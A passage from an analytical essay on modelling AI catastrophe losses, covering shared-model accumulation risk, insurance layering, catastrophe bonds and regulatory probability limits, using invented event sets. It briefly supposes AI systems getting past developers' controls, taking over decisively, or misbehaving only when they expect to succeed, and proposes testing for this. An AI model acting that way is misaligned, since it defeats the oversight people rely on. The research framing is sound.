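| Total loss at every crossing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Perrier describes this as a toy model and doesn't fit it to any data. Nobody has identified a parameter of this kind for AI, located its threshold or measured how damage grows beyond it. The model also reduces a complicated system to one number and leaves out how people might respond after the system crosses the threshold. It can produce either a continuum or two clusters, so it isn't evidence for either. In both cases, if researchers find such a parameter, Perrier's advice to monitor it and keep it well away from the threshold would still hold.

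### Many losses from one cause

Losses can also form two clusters without a superintelligent AI. If thousands of firms use the same model, a fault in it can make them all fail at once, which insurers call accumulation.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. They found that the only truly new problem for insurers was dependence on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. An insurable risk normally has independent losses, a limit on the largest possible loss and an affordable premium. In their assessment, the risk from this dependence meets none of these conditions. None of the products publicly offered cover for losses that build up across the market when one model fails.

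The mapping relies mostly on marketing material and public filings, so it can't show what insurers would pay. The claim that losses have no limit is also too strong for insurers' losses, since policies cap each payout. Leung and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at a major AI provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market.

The insurance broker Aon has given similar warnings. According to Leung and colleagues, Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one company but could not easily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". In November 2026, Aon warned that growing reliance on AI could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026).

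Gallagher Re made its warning in a March 2026 paper with MIT and the AI insurance firm Testudo, according to Mixides (2026). Bolivar reports that the paper contrasts AI failures with natural disasters, which have clearer limits in space and time. The paper also notes that contracts often limit what an AI vendor owes its customers, so the cost of a shared failure would fall mostly on the thousands of firms using the model.

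Averages hide this problem. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $10m. The expected total loss is $100m per year, regardless of how the failures are related. The table shows what happens when none, half or all of each firm's risk comes from a shared model whose failure hits every firm at once.

| Share of risk from the shared model | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Average over the worst 1% of years |
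|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $180m | $190m | $190m |
| Half | $100m | $120m | $10bn | $5.1bn |
| All | $100m | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |

The half-shared case could mislead an insurer that looks only at the 1-in-100-year loss. This loss falls from $180m to $120m because the firms have fewer separate failures, but the average loss in the worst 1% of years becomes about 27 times as large. The losses form two clusters, one around $50m and one at $10bn, with almost nothing between them.

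Real failures would probably fill part of this gap, because a fault might affect only some tasks and some firms could switch to another model within hours. If a shared failure could affect from 5% to 100% of the firms, losses would range from $500m to $10bn. The gap is therefore widest when a failure disables every firm that uses the model and no substitute is available.

#### Whether using several providers helps

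Using different providers may protect firms less than it seems. Zurich and the University of St. Gallen found that seemingly independent systems may share hidden weaknesses (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Losses can therefore spread even among firms that use different providers (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*).

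In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that used the correlation between every pair of AI models predicted only 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that makes all the models fail together, which pairwise correlations can't reveal. Two groups of AI models can have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often the whole group fails.

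Seventeen joint failures is a small sample, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A test question with a wrong answer key would also look like a joint failure. These are test errors rather than losses, and a firm may catch an error before it does harm. Still, an insurer would miss the excess if it measured how often two providers fail together and extrapolated to the whole market.

The problem may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, argues that something similar can happen inside a company, where employees who defer to an AI system make better decisions on average but tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Productivity statistics would show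 the better average but not the heavier tail of losses.

### What a partial disaster does to later risk

Mid-sized disasters also matter because they can change the chance of a larger one. A mid-sized disaster might frighten governments into imposing restrictions that prevent the most severe losses. It might also change little, or leave society weaker, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Suppose a total loss has a 0.1% chance each year and partial disasters happen at a rate of 6% a year. If people learn nothing from partial disasters, the chance of a total loss over 20 years is about 2.0%. If the first one leads to restrictions that cut the yearly risk of total loss by 90%, the 20-year chance falls to 1.2%. If it instead weakens society and doubles that risk, the chance rises to 2.8%.

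If partial disasters were very rare, most of the benefit of learning from them would disappear. With one-tenth as many, the same restrictions would lower the 20-year chance only to 1.9%, because a warning would rarely come in time. People who expect a decisive takeover therefore have a reason to want restrictions before any disaster has justified them.

Nuclear power has a longer record of such responses. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014. After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry introduced full-scale control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and risk models for each plant. Among accidents that cost at least $20m, the median cost fell from $283m before 1980 to $77m afterwards, but the tail became much heavier, with an index of about 0.55. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for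 almost 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety systems at nuclear plants may suppress small accidents while allowing larger ones, a pattern researchers have seen in other complex technologies. The evidence is limited because companies may also have started reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median loss per accident without making plants safer.

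Responses to the AI incidents of 2026 have been quick but narrow. OpenAI partially paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and the US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after 19 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards.

These responses look more like repairs than a lasting limit on the worst outcomes. The incidents were also small, so they are weak evidence of how governments would react to a $50bn loss. An analyst can mostly ignore this feedback when estimating a curve for next year only, but over a 20-year forecast it could matter as much as the tail index.

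### A mixture of a continuous body and an extreme mass

An analyst doesn't have to choose between a continuum and two clusters. A mixture model has a continuous body for losses that people can contain and a separate probability for the extreme outcome. If b(x) is the yearly rate of losses of at least x in the body, and q is the yearly rate of an extreme event of size M, the combined rate for any x up to M is

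Λ(x) = b(x) + q.

With q at zero, the model is a continuum. With no body, it is an endpoint scenario.

The table uses the same invented body as before, in which losses of at least $50bn occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and have a tail index of 1. The extreme event costs $50tn.

| Yearly chance that a loss reaches | Body alone | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
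| $500bn | 0.60% | 0.61% | 0.70% |
| $5tn | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.16% |
| $50tn | 0.006% | 0.016% | 0.11% |

In the last column, the extreme event is only 1.6% of all events that cost at least $50bn. Adding it barely changes the curve up to $500bn, so an insurer whose policies cap its losses at that amount could use the body alone. A government could not, because at $50tn nearly all the probability comes from q. The curve is almost flat between $5tn and $50tn, which is the gap between the clusters.

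Nuclear accidents may follow such a mixture. Sornette and other researchers use the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that is statistically different from smaller events of the same kind, so extending the curve fitted to those events would not predict it. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) tested whether the largest nuclear accidents fit the pattern of the others and concluded that they are dragon kings. The proposed mechanism is that a radiation release above some threshold becomes a runaway disaster, and the damage then depends on where the plant is. But researchers could detect this separate class only because several such accidents had already happened. AI has no equivalent record, so an analyst can use data on smaller losses to estimate b but not q.

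A lack of mid-sized AI disasters would be evidence against a continuum, but it would not show whether AI is safe or whether losses fall into two clusters. Suppose three views start out equally likely. On the continuum view, AI losses of at least $10bn happen at a rate of 0.3 a year. On the two-cluster view, the rate is 0.01, with a substantial risk of total loss. On the view that AI is safe, the rate is also 0.01, but total loss is almost impossible. After five years without a loss of at least $10bn, the probability of the continuum view falls to about 10%. The other two views rise to about 45% each and remain equally likely, because they predict the same rate.

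Evidence about containment would be more useful. For each incident, and in controlled tests, developers could record how far the system got, who stopped it and how close it came to the next stage. If people contain serious incidents about as reliably as minor ones, more of the probability belongs in the body of the distribution. If containment gets much harder as a system gains more access and more copies of itself, q should be higher. Researchers could also test whether models behave worse when they believe they can succeed, since a system that misbehaves only then would leave few smaller failures to record. For accumulation, they could measure how often all the leading models fail on the same task, as Chen did, and how many firms would have no working substitute when that happens.

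## What the curve changes in decisions

Estimating a whole curve takes far more work than estimating one probability, and is worthwhile only if it can change a decision. Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally priced safety measures. Measure X halves the rates of the three smallest events in the invented event set: provider failures, forced withdrawals and cyberattacks. Measure Y cuts the rate of the civilisation-scale loss by a tenth, from 0.001 to 0.0009 a year, and changes nothing else.

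| | No measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $59bn | $57bn | $54bn |
| Chance of a loss of at least $1bn | 53% | 32% | 53% |
| Chance of a loss of at least $50bn | 5.9% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Chance of a loss of at least $500bn | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Chance of a loss of at least $50tn | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| 1-in-20-year loss | $50bn | $5bn | $50bn |
| Average over the worst 5% of years | $1.14tn | $1.12tn | $1.04tn |

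All rows except the first count only the largest loss in a year. Y reduces the average annual loss more than X does, by $5bn compared with $2bn. X reduces the 1-in-20-year loss more, because it brings the chance of losing at least $50bn below 5%. The drop from $50bn to $5bn is exaggerated because the event set has no losses between those amounts. If a more realistic set included such losses, X would lower the 1-in-20-year loss by less.

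Even for someone who cares mainly about bad years, the choice depends on how they measure them, because X has the smaller 1-in-20-year loss and Y has the smaller average loss over the worst 5% of years.

Y's lead also depends on the yearly rate of the civilisation-scale loss, which is the number analysts know least about. If that rate is r, Y saves an average of a tenth of r × $50tn a year. This equals X's $2bn when r is 0.0004, or once in 2,500 years. If the event is any rarer, X also does better on average loss. But being unsure of the rate isn't a reason to choose X. With equal odds on 0.001 and 0.0001, the average rate is 0.00055, and Y still saves $2.75bn.

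The better option also depends on who is choosing. A company or an insurer can't lose $50tn. If the most that someone can lose in the largest event is C, Y saves them a tenth of 0.001 × C, which is less than $2bn whenever C is below $20tn. An organisation that could bear all of the smaller losses but less than $20tn of the largest would do better with X.

### Choices that don't need the whole curve

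If one of two measures lowers the curve more at every loss size and costs no more than the other, everyone who prefers smaller losses should choose it, however much weight they give to disasters. If all the options affect only the largest event, comparing its probability under each option is enough. For example, an endpoint scenario works well for a laboratory choosing between two ways to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, provided that neither disrupts ordinary users.

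A government that can afford both measures doesn't have to rank them. Judged by average loss, X is worth buying if it costs less than $2bn a year, and Y if it costs less than $5bn. But an endpoint analyst would value X at zero. If X cost $0.1bn a year and Y cost $10bn, that analyst would reject both and miss a net gain of $1.9bn a year from X.

### Whether the extreme outweighs everything else

Some people would choose Y almost regardless of the rate. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could stay habitable for a billion more years, so extinction would also prevent nearly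 all of the history people might have had.

This argument moves the point at which X and Y tie. If the largest event is extinction, and the only loss counted is 8 billion lives valued at $10m each, Y beats X as long as extinction is more likely than once in 4 million years. Counting future generations would lower that threshold further.

Three things could weaken the case for Y:

- Parfit's argument gives special weight only to losses that humanity can't recover from. If Y mostly prevents collapses that people would rebuild from, it gets little of that weight.
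- Some philosophers hold that people who never come to exist lose nothing. On that view the two wars are close to equally bad.
- X might also make the largest event less likely, as on Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, where smaller shocks wear society down. With the largest loss at $50tn, X would win on average loss if it cut that event's rate by more than 6%. If the event is extinction, X would need to cut the rate by about 10%, as much as Y does.

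#### Weitzman's theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion without counting future people. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to someone who has less, and they measure how much more with a number called relative risk aversion, γ. Halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar 2^γ times as valuable to them, or eight times if γ is 3.

With γ at 3, if the $50tn loss falls evenly on everyone in a year when world output is $120tn, it does as much harm as $116tn of small losses. X and Y then tie when the event happens once in 5,800 years instead of once in 2,500. At the same γ, if a disaster takes 99% of output, each dollar lost counts on average about 5,000 times as much as a dollar of a small loss. At 99.9% it counts about 500,000 times as much, and the weight grows without limit as the loss approaches all of output.

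Expected harm is finite only if probabilities fall faster than this weight grows. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that they may not. Even if damage follows a bell curve, its exact width is unknown, and averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a heavier tail. New data doesn't remove this effect. If the tail is heavy enough, expected harm is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Weitzman's main example was climate change, but the argument applies to any catastrophe whose limits are unknown.

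Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A draft by Nordhaus describes the extreme case as a combination of heavy tails and unlimited exposure. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* reports that Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that societies would spend unlimited amounts to avoid such an outcome. People accept small risks of death for modest sums every day, which suggests that they put a finite value on avoiding even death.

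Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare measures by how much loss they prevent on average. If Y cuts the chance of an infinite loss by a tenth and X cuts it by a millionth, both save an infinite amount, even though Y is better at preventing the loss. Ranking them requires either capping the loss or comparing the probabilities directly. With a cap, the average again depends heavily on a maximum that no data can supply, as it did with the fitted tails.

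#### What a fitted distribution changed

Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, studied losses worse than an ordinary recession but short of the end of the world. They used 99 falls in consumption across 24 countries and 157 falls in output across 36 countries. Each fall was roughly 10% or more, and some dated from the 19th century. A country entered such a disaster in about 3.8% of normal years, and the average fall was just over 20%.

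Economists have tried to estimate investors' risk aversion from share prices. Shares have returned about five percentage points a year more than short-term government debt, after an adjustment for company borrowing. One explanation is that shares lose value in disasters, when people most need the money, so investors demand extra return for holding them. If economists know how often disasters happen and how large they are, they can work out how risk-averse investors must be to demand that much.

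Earlier work used the recorded disaster sizes directly. Barro and Jin fitted power laws to them instead, which changed the answer. The table shows their results for consumption, with the tail index measured on the ratio of normal consumption to consumption in the disaster.

| Description of disaster sizes | Tail index | Implied risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| One power law | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Recorded sizes | None fitted | About 3.5 |
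| Two power laws, joined at a fall of 27.5% | 4.2 for the larger disasters | 3.0 |

The single power law gave too few large disasters, while the two joined power laws matched the records well. Only 22 of the 99 disasters lie above the join, but they largely determine the result. Barro and Jin think estimates based on the recorded sizes overstate risk aversion, because data tend to be missing for the largest disasters, when governments were fighting wars or had collapsed. Brzeziński (2013), in *Relative risk aversion and power-law distribution of macroeconomic disasters*, got the same results with a more refined method and more data.

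The change from 3.5 to 3 is modest, and the new estimate's 95% interval, about 2 to 4, includes the old estimate. The break-even point between X and Y moves only from once in 6,800 years to once in 5,800. A better description of the distribution can correct a number that economists care about without changing a particular decision.

The severity distribution of these disasters has a tail light enough to keep the expected harm finite. On the fitted curve, a country's chance of losing 90% of its consumption is about one in 450,000 a year. *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, on Overcoming Bias, used an earlier version of the research to argue that economic downturns don't threaten humanity's existence.

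Barro and Jin recognise that this doesn't refute Weitzman. Even about 5,000 yearly observations would probably include no examples of a separate kind of disaster with a 0.01% yearly chance. In their model, any chance of total loss makes the extra return on shares infinite, and any cap below total loss makes it finite again. As a possible solution, they suggest that no asset can pay its owner after the world has ended, so investors have no reason to prefer government debt as protection. Calm financial markets are therefore very weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

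The case for basing a decision on the most extreme outcome is strongest for someone who counts everyone's losses and has good reason to think that Y works. It is of little use to an insurer, which pays only up to a limit.

### Dividing a curve into layers

Insurers rarely carry a whole curve. They divide it into layers, each with a lower limit a and an upper limit b. A layer pays the part of each loss that falls between the two, so the layer from $1bn to $5bn pays nothing for a $1bn loss and $4bn for a $50bn loss. Its average annual cost is the area under the curve of annual rates between those limits:

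∫ₐᵇ Λ(x) dx,

where Λ(x) is the combined rate of events that cost at least x. The table divides the invented event set this way, as if insurance covered every loss.

| Part of each loss | Possible carrier | Chance of a payment in a year | Average annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1bn | Private insurers | 53% | $0.8bn |
| $1bn to $5bn | A pool funded by AI developers | 23% | $1.0bn |
| $5bn to $50bn | Reinsurers and bond investors | 5.9% | $2.7bn |
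| $50bn to $500bn | The state | 1.1% | $5.0bn |
| $500bn to $50tn | Nobody | 0.1% | $49.5bn |

The carriers are illustrative, but the $50bn boundary has some support. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. As a rule of thumb, it classifies losses above $50bn as "societal-scale", meaning that private markets can hardly insure them.

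Together, the three lowest layers cost about $4.5bn a year. Making the civilisation-scale loss ten times as likely would raise that cost by only about 10%, and making the loss ten times as large would not change the cost. Private insurers can therefore set prices without agreeing on how likely a civilisation-scale loss is.

X saves the three lowest layers $2bn a year, while Y saves them $5m. Because insurers would gain 400 times as much from X, they would offer premium discounts for X and almost none for Y. A state that covered losses up to $500bn would gain only about $45m a year from Y in its own layer. If governments want Y because of the losses that no contract covers, they will have to require it or pay for it.

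The United States already covers nuclear accidents in layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500m, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13bn, and the government covers the rest. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain that under the country's terrorism programme, each insurer instead starts by paying a deductible based on its premiums. Above a certain threshold, the government then pays most of the remaining losses. If total insured losses stay below a legal limit, the government must recover much or all of what it paid through surcharges on later premiums.

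Collecting the money afterwards lets the government offer cover without first estimating a fair price, which suits a risk whose loss curve is unknown. But it also gives insurers less reason to avoid the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit.

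### Proposals for insuring AI catastrophes

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage for the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The left side of the curve matters most for the pool, because losses there are frequent enough for a few years of claims to correct a bad estimate. The federal tier depends on the right side, and its cost varies with whether coverage has an upper limit. In the invented set, covering everything above $50bn costs an average of $54.5bn a year, but $5bn if coverage stops at $500bn.

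Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on nuclear law to propose that AI developers be liable for catastrophic losses even if they took reasonable care. Nobody else would share that liability, and the law would limit the amount. Developers would also have to carry insurance, because a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims. With a limit, the insurer needs to know the curve only up to that amount, but the developer pays for only part of the losses. If the limit were $13.5bn, about the size of the first two nuclear layers, developers in the invented set would pay an average of $2.3bn a year towards losses that average $59bn.

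Trout's proposal also covers events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. This would produce lessons from near misses, but someone would have to judge how bad each one might have been. Some legal scholars would go further and make developers pay punitive damages based on the loss a near miss could have caused. A court would then need the severity distribution for that kind of event, including the part with no records.

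Catastrophe bonds need the least information. Investors put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, and the issuer uses it to pay for the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers, with coupons that rise or fall according to an independent safety index. It assumes that investors would lose 2% a year on average and would want another four to six times that amount for taking the risk, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the bonds could raise $350m to $500m.

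Pricing a bond that pays out in full or not at all requires only one point on the curve, the yearly probability that the bond is triggered. The high coupon leaves room for error in that estimate. Even with a 10% coupon, investors would break even if the true probability were five times the estimate. But the proposed $500m fund is far smaller than the losses it is meant for, and would cover only 1% of the hypothetical $50bn cyberattack.

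The coupon alone can't show how risky investors think AI is, though AI Frontiers also hopes the bonds would reveal this. A 12% coupon could reflect a 2% expected loss plus an extra charge of 10%, or a 4% expected loss plus an extra charge of 8%. Investors would probably want a large extra charge for AI, because a disaster big enough to trigger the bond would also bring down AI shares.

A bond's trigger determines which curve an analyst has to estimate. A bond that pays when courts award damages depends on legal liability, and one that pays when industry losses exceed a set total depends on the aggregate curve. A third kind pays when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a specified amount of resources. It can pay quickly, and the analyst has to estimate only the event's frequency, but the payment may bear little relation to the damage.

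### The market in late 2026

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability insurance has been available since January (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By August, 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force, and state-licensed insurers offered no replacement cover (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

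More than 60 property and liability insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Policies that explicitly cover AI pay at most $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300m of cover, roughly a thousandth of the losses that its Preparedness Framework calls severe harm.

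CSIS cites an assessment in which generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Two of those tests concern loss frequency and the largest possible loss, which are the two ends of an exceedance curve. It fails the third because insurers can't see how their customers use AI.

An exclusion moves a loss from the insurer to the customer without making it smaller. Exclusions could make society's losses larger if insurers all introduce them at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, warns that a disaster with $100bn of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. Insurers might withdraw in a panic, and firms and investors might abandon AI. The report cites the September 11 attacks as a precedent, because a lack of terrorism cover afterwards halted building projects and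 grounded aircraft. Fear and the loss of trust would also reduce spending, so it is hard to say how much of the loss better insurance could prevent.

Swiss Re doubts that private insurers could carry the largest losses. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital*, describes a September report in which the reinsurer puts extreme cyber accumulation, pandemics and widespread infrastructure failures beyond private capacity "by definition". The report recommends combining public money, reinsurance and capital markets. Swiss Re has a commercial interest in public support for risks it does not want to hold. Hinton's account also gives no dollar figure for the limit, which a government would need to decide where its own layer of coverage should begin.

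Prices for cyber insurance, which covers some AI losses, fell through most of this period. American cyber claims rose 20% in 2025, and the share of premiums that insurers paid out rose from 48.7% to 53% (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Yet prices fell in early 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. They were still falling in October, despite a warning from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). By December American prices had levelled off, and S&P Global Ratings expected that they might rise in late 2027 (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*).

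The falling prices may reflect competition among many insurers for the same customers rather than a low chance of large AI losses. An ordinary year's claims also contain almost no information about rare disasters, since about 95% of years in the invented event set pass without a $50bn cyberattack. American cyber premiums came to about $9.5bn in 2025, so the Federal Insurance Office's 1-in-1,000-year ransomware loss of $49bn would exceed five years of premiums at that level.

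### Limits at several severities

Regulators face the same choice as the government with measures X and Y. If they look only at losses of $1bn or more, the threshold California uses, X appears to do a lot and Y almost nothing. If they look only at the end of civilisation, X appears useless. They could instead set a maximum yearly probability for each of several loss sizes.

Dutch planners have used a guideline of this kind for hazardous industrial sites. The yearly chance of an accident that kills at least ten people should be below one in 100,000, and the chance of one that kills at least 100 should be below one in 10 million. The limit falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, so the guideline is stricter about large accidents than a limit on average deaths would be.

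The next table applies four invented limits to the event set.

| Loss of at least | Highest chance allowed | No measure | With X | With Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 40% | 53% | 32% | 53% |
| $50bn | 4% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| $500bn | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| $50tn | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.09% |

X meets the first two limits, and neither X nor Y meets the other two. A regulator who ranked measures by average loss would pick Y and might stop there. With four limits, the regulator would require X, look for another measure to make the $500bn disruption slightly rarer, and conclude that Y is far too weak, because the chance of a $50tn loss has to fall by 90%. Developers also couldn't offset a higher chance of catastrophe with fewer outages.

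A regulator would also need to respond differently to each limit. When outages cost more than the limit allows, it can fine the provider and wait for next year's figures. Waiting for a $50tn loss before responding makes no sense, so the regulator would have to act on warning signs, for example by stopping a training run when a model gets past controls that its developer had relied on.

Limits on losses to society also have to be divided among companies. If ten developers each have a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a $50tn loss, each appears to meet the last limit, but their combined chance is about ten times that limit. Accumulation causes a similar problem at lower severities, because a bank and a hospital may each meet their own limits while depending on the same model.

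Limits on the chance of smaller losses would also make regulators count the cost of their own precautions. Suppose they withdraw suspect models twice as often, and this cuts the rate of the civilisation-scale loss by a tenth. The policy costs $1bn a year and saves $5bn on average, but raises the chance of a loss of at least $5bn from 23% to 37%. A regulator that limits the chance of a loss that size might keep the policy but give customers more notice, or require providers to keep an older model available as a substitute.

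The limits for the largest losses are the hardest to enforce. A few years of records could show that $1bn losses are happening too often, but no record could show whether the chance of a $50tn loss is 0.01% or 0.1%. A developer could appear to meet the limit for a $50tn loss by changing one assumption in its model, so the regulator would need a way to check the assumptions.

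## Checking a curve and knowing when to report none

A regulator who receives a loss curve from a developer has to decide whether to believe it, usually without the time or data to build another. Four checks help, ordered from the part of the curve that the regulator can test against records to the part that depends on judgement. A curve that fails an early check may not need the later ones.

### Frequent losses against a year of records

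Suppose a curve with a tail index of 1 implies 400 AI incidents a year that cost at least $1m, and therefore about 40 that cost at least $10m. Chance alone would usually keep the yearly count above $1m between about 360 and 440, so a complete record of 600 would show that something is wrong. The assumed rate may be too low, or incidents may cluster while the model assumes they are independent. A count of 200 is harder to interpret, because companies may not have disclosed the rest.

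The check gets weaker as losses get larger. In the invented event set, losses of at least $1bn happen 0.76 times a year on average. A year without any has a 47% chance, so it is hardly evidence. Four in one year has a chance of less than 1%, so it would be a good reason to distrust the curve.

Even ten years of records can be too few to settle a large disagreement between a model and recorded losses. Verisk's model puts the average insured loss from natural catastrophes at $171bn a year, but recorded losses averaged $134bn over the past ten years, after adjustment for inflation and growth in insured property. Verisk argues that warming has raised the hazard above the historical record and that a single quiet year "carries little signal", though the same is true of a single costly year. Its published figures suggest that yearly losses have a standard deviation of very roughly $80bn, which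 gives a ten-year average a standard error of about $25bn. The $37bn gap could therefore be due to chance, or the model's estimate could be somewhat too high.

### Agreement between independent teams

If records can't test the larger losses, a reader can ask whether another team would get a similar curve from the same portfolio. Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens* (2023), a study by a reinsurance broker, compares three commercial models of cyber catastrophes, from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS. The broker also ran the three models on one synthetic portfolio of policies from around the world, according to the cyber insurer Coalition. Insurance Insider ILS's *Cyber models' view of risk not necessarily converging* gives the results:

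| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-50-year loss | $5.5bn | $24.4bn | 4.4 |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $15.6bn | $33.4bn | 2.1 |

Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* calls it counter-intuitive that the range of model estimates narrows for rarer losses. This is only slightly reassuring, because the highest estimate of the 1-in-50-year loss is well above the lowest estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss. One model gives a $20bn loss a yearly chance of more than 2%, and another gives it less than 0.5%.

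In *Refocusing the Lens* (2024), Guy Carpenter ran updated models on the same 50,000 policyholders as the year before and concluded that modelled losses were "not necessarily converging". Guidewire Cyence had removed some of its most severe events to make extreme losses plausible. CyberCube had raised its tail losses because it now expected the largest events to hit more companies. Guy Carpenter had expected the models to agree better on large companies, because these account for most of the worst losses and data on them are relatively good. They didn't, because the vendors disagree about what could cause an extreme event and how large it could be.

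Hurricane modellers had the same trouble after decades of work. In PropertyCasualty360's *Model Wars* (2006), Karen Clark said that models could differ by only 10% or 20% in some areas but "by a factor of five or more" in others.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if the teams share inputs. All three cyber models start from American data and extend them to other countries. They agree fairly well on ransomware, partly because all three vendors have seen the same rise in attacks, and partly because CyberCube started listing ransomware as a separate type of cover, as the other two already did. Two AI loss curves that rely on the same expert panel should count as one opinion about the tail. Guy Carpenter advises insurers to give the reasons models differ as much attention as the size of the differences. For AI, a good start would be to give two teams the same list of firms and the same definition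 of loss, so that any remaining gap comes from their views of the risk.

### The assumption that moves the tail most

After building a curve, an analyst can change one assumption at a time and recalculate. The next table does this for the invented losses of at least $50bn, starting from a rate of 0.06 a year, a tail index of 1 and no separate extreme event. Those assumptions give a 1-in-200-year loss of about $600bn and, with losses capped at $50tn, an average annual loss of about $24bn.

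| Assumption changed | Range tried | 1-in-200-year loss | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 1.5 to 0.7 | $260bn to $1.7tn | $9bn to $72bn |
| Yearly rate of losses of at least $50bn | 0.03 to 0.12 | $300bn to $1.2tn | $12bn to $47bn |
| Yearly rate of a $50tn event | 0 to 0.001 | $600bn to $750bn | $24bn to $74bn |

The tail index changes the 1-in-200-year loss most, and a range this wide is normal for an index fitted to a few dozen losses. The extreme event barely affects the 1-in-200-year loss but can triple the average. An insurer setting its capital should therefore examine the tail index first, while a government that uses the average should examine the extreme event just as closely.

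In a sensitivity analysis, the range for each assumption should cover the values that informed people defend. Varying every assumption by 10% shows which one the formula is most sensitive to, but that may be an assumption whose value everybody knows to within 1%.

### Missing events

Changing a model's assumptions can't reveal what the model leaves out. On February 22, 2011, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck Christchurch, New Zealand, and cost insurers more than $10bn. According to the modelling firm RMS (2016), the earthquake occurred on a fault that nobody had mapped, and the models available at the time did not capture how much damage liquefaction could do. In liquefaction, shaking makes wet, loose soil behave like a liquid, so even a sound building can sink or tilt beyond repair. Liquefaction and landslides caused a third of the insured losses to homes in the 2010–11 series of earthquakes.

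Underwriters had been relaxed about New Zealand, which had not had a major loss since 1987, and reinsurers valued it as a risk unrelated to the others they covered. Ten years after the earthquake series, it was still the second-costliest insured earthquake loss in history, according to *Preparing for a 1-in-1000-Year Loss* (Barksby, 2021).

Modellers may also overestimate. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that after another Christchurch earthquake in June 2011, the modelling firm Eqecat estimated $3bn to $5bn of additional insured losses, while three senior reinsurance underwriters estimated $1bn or less.

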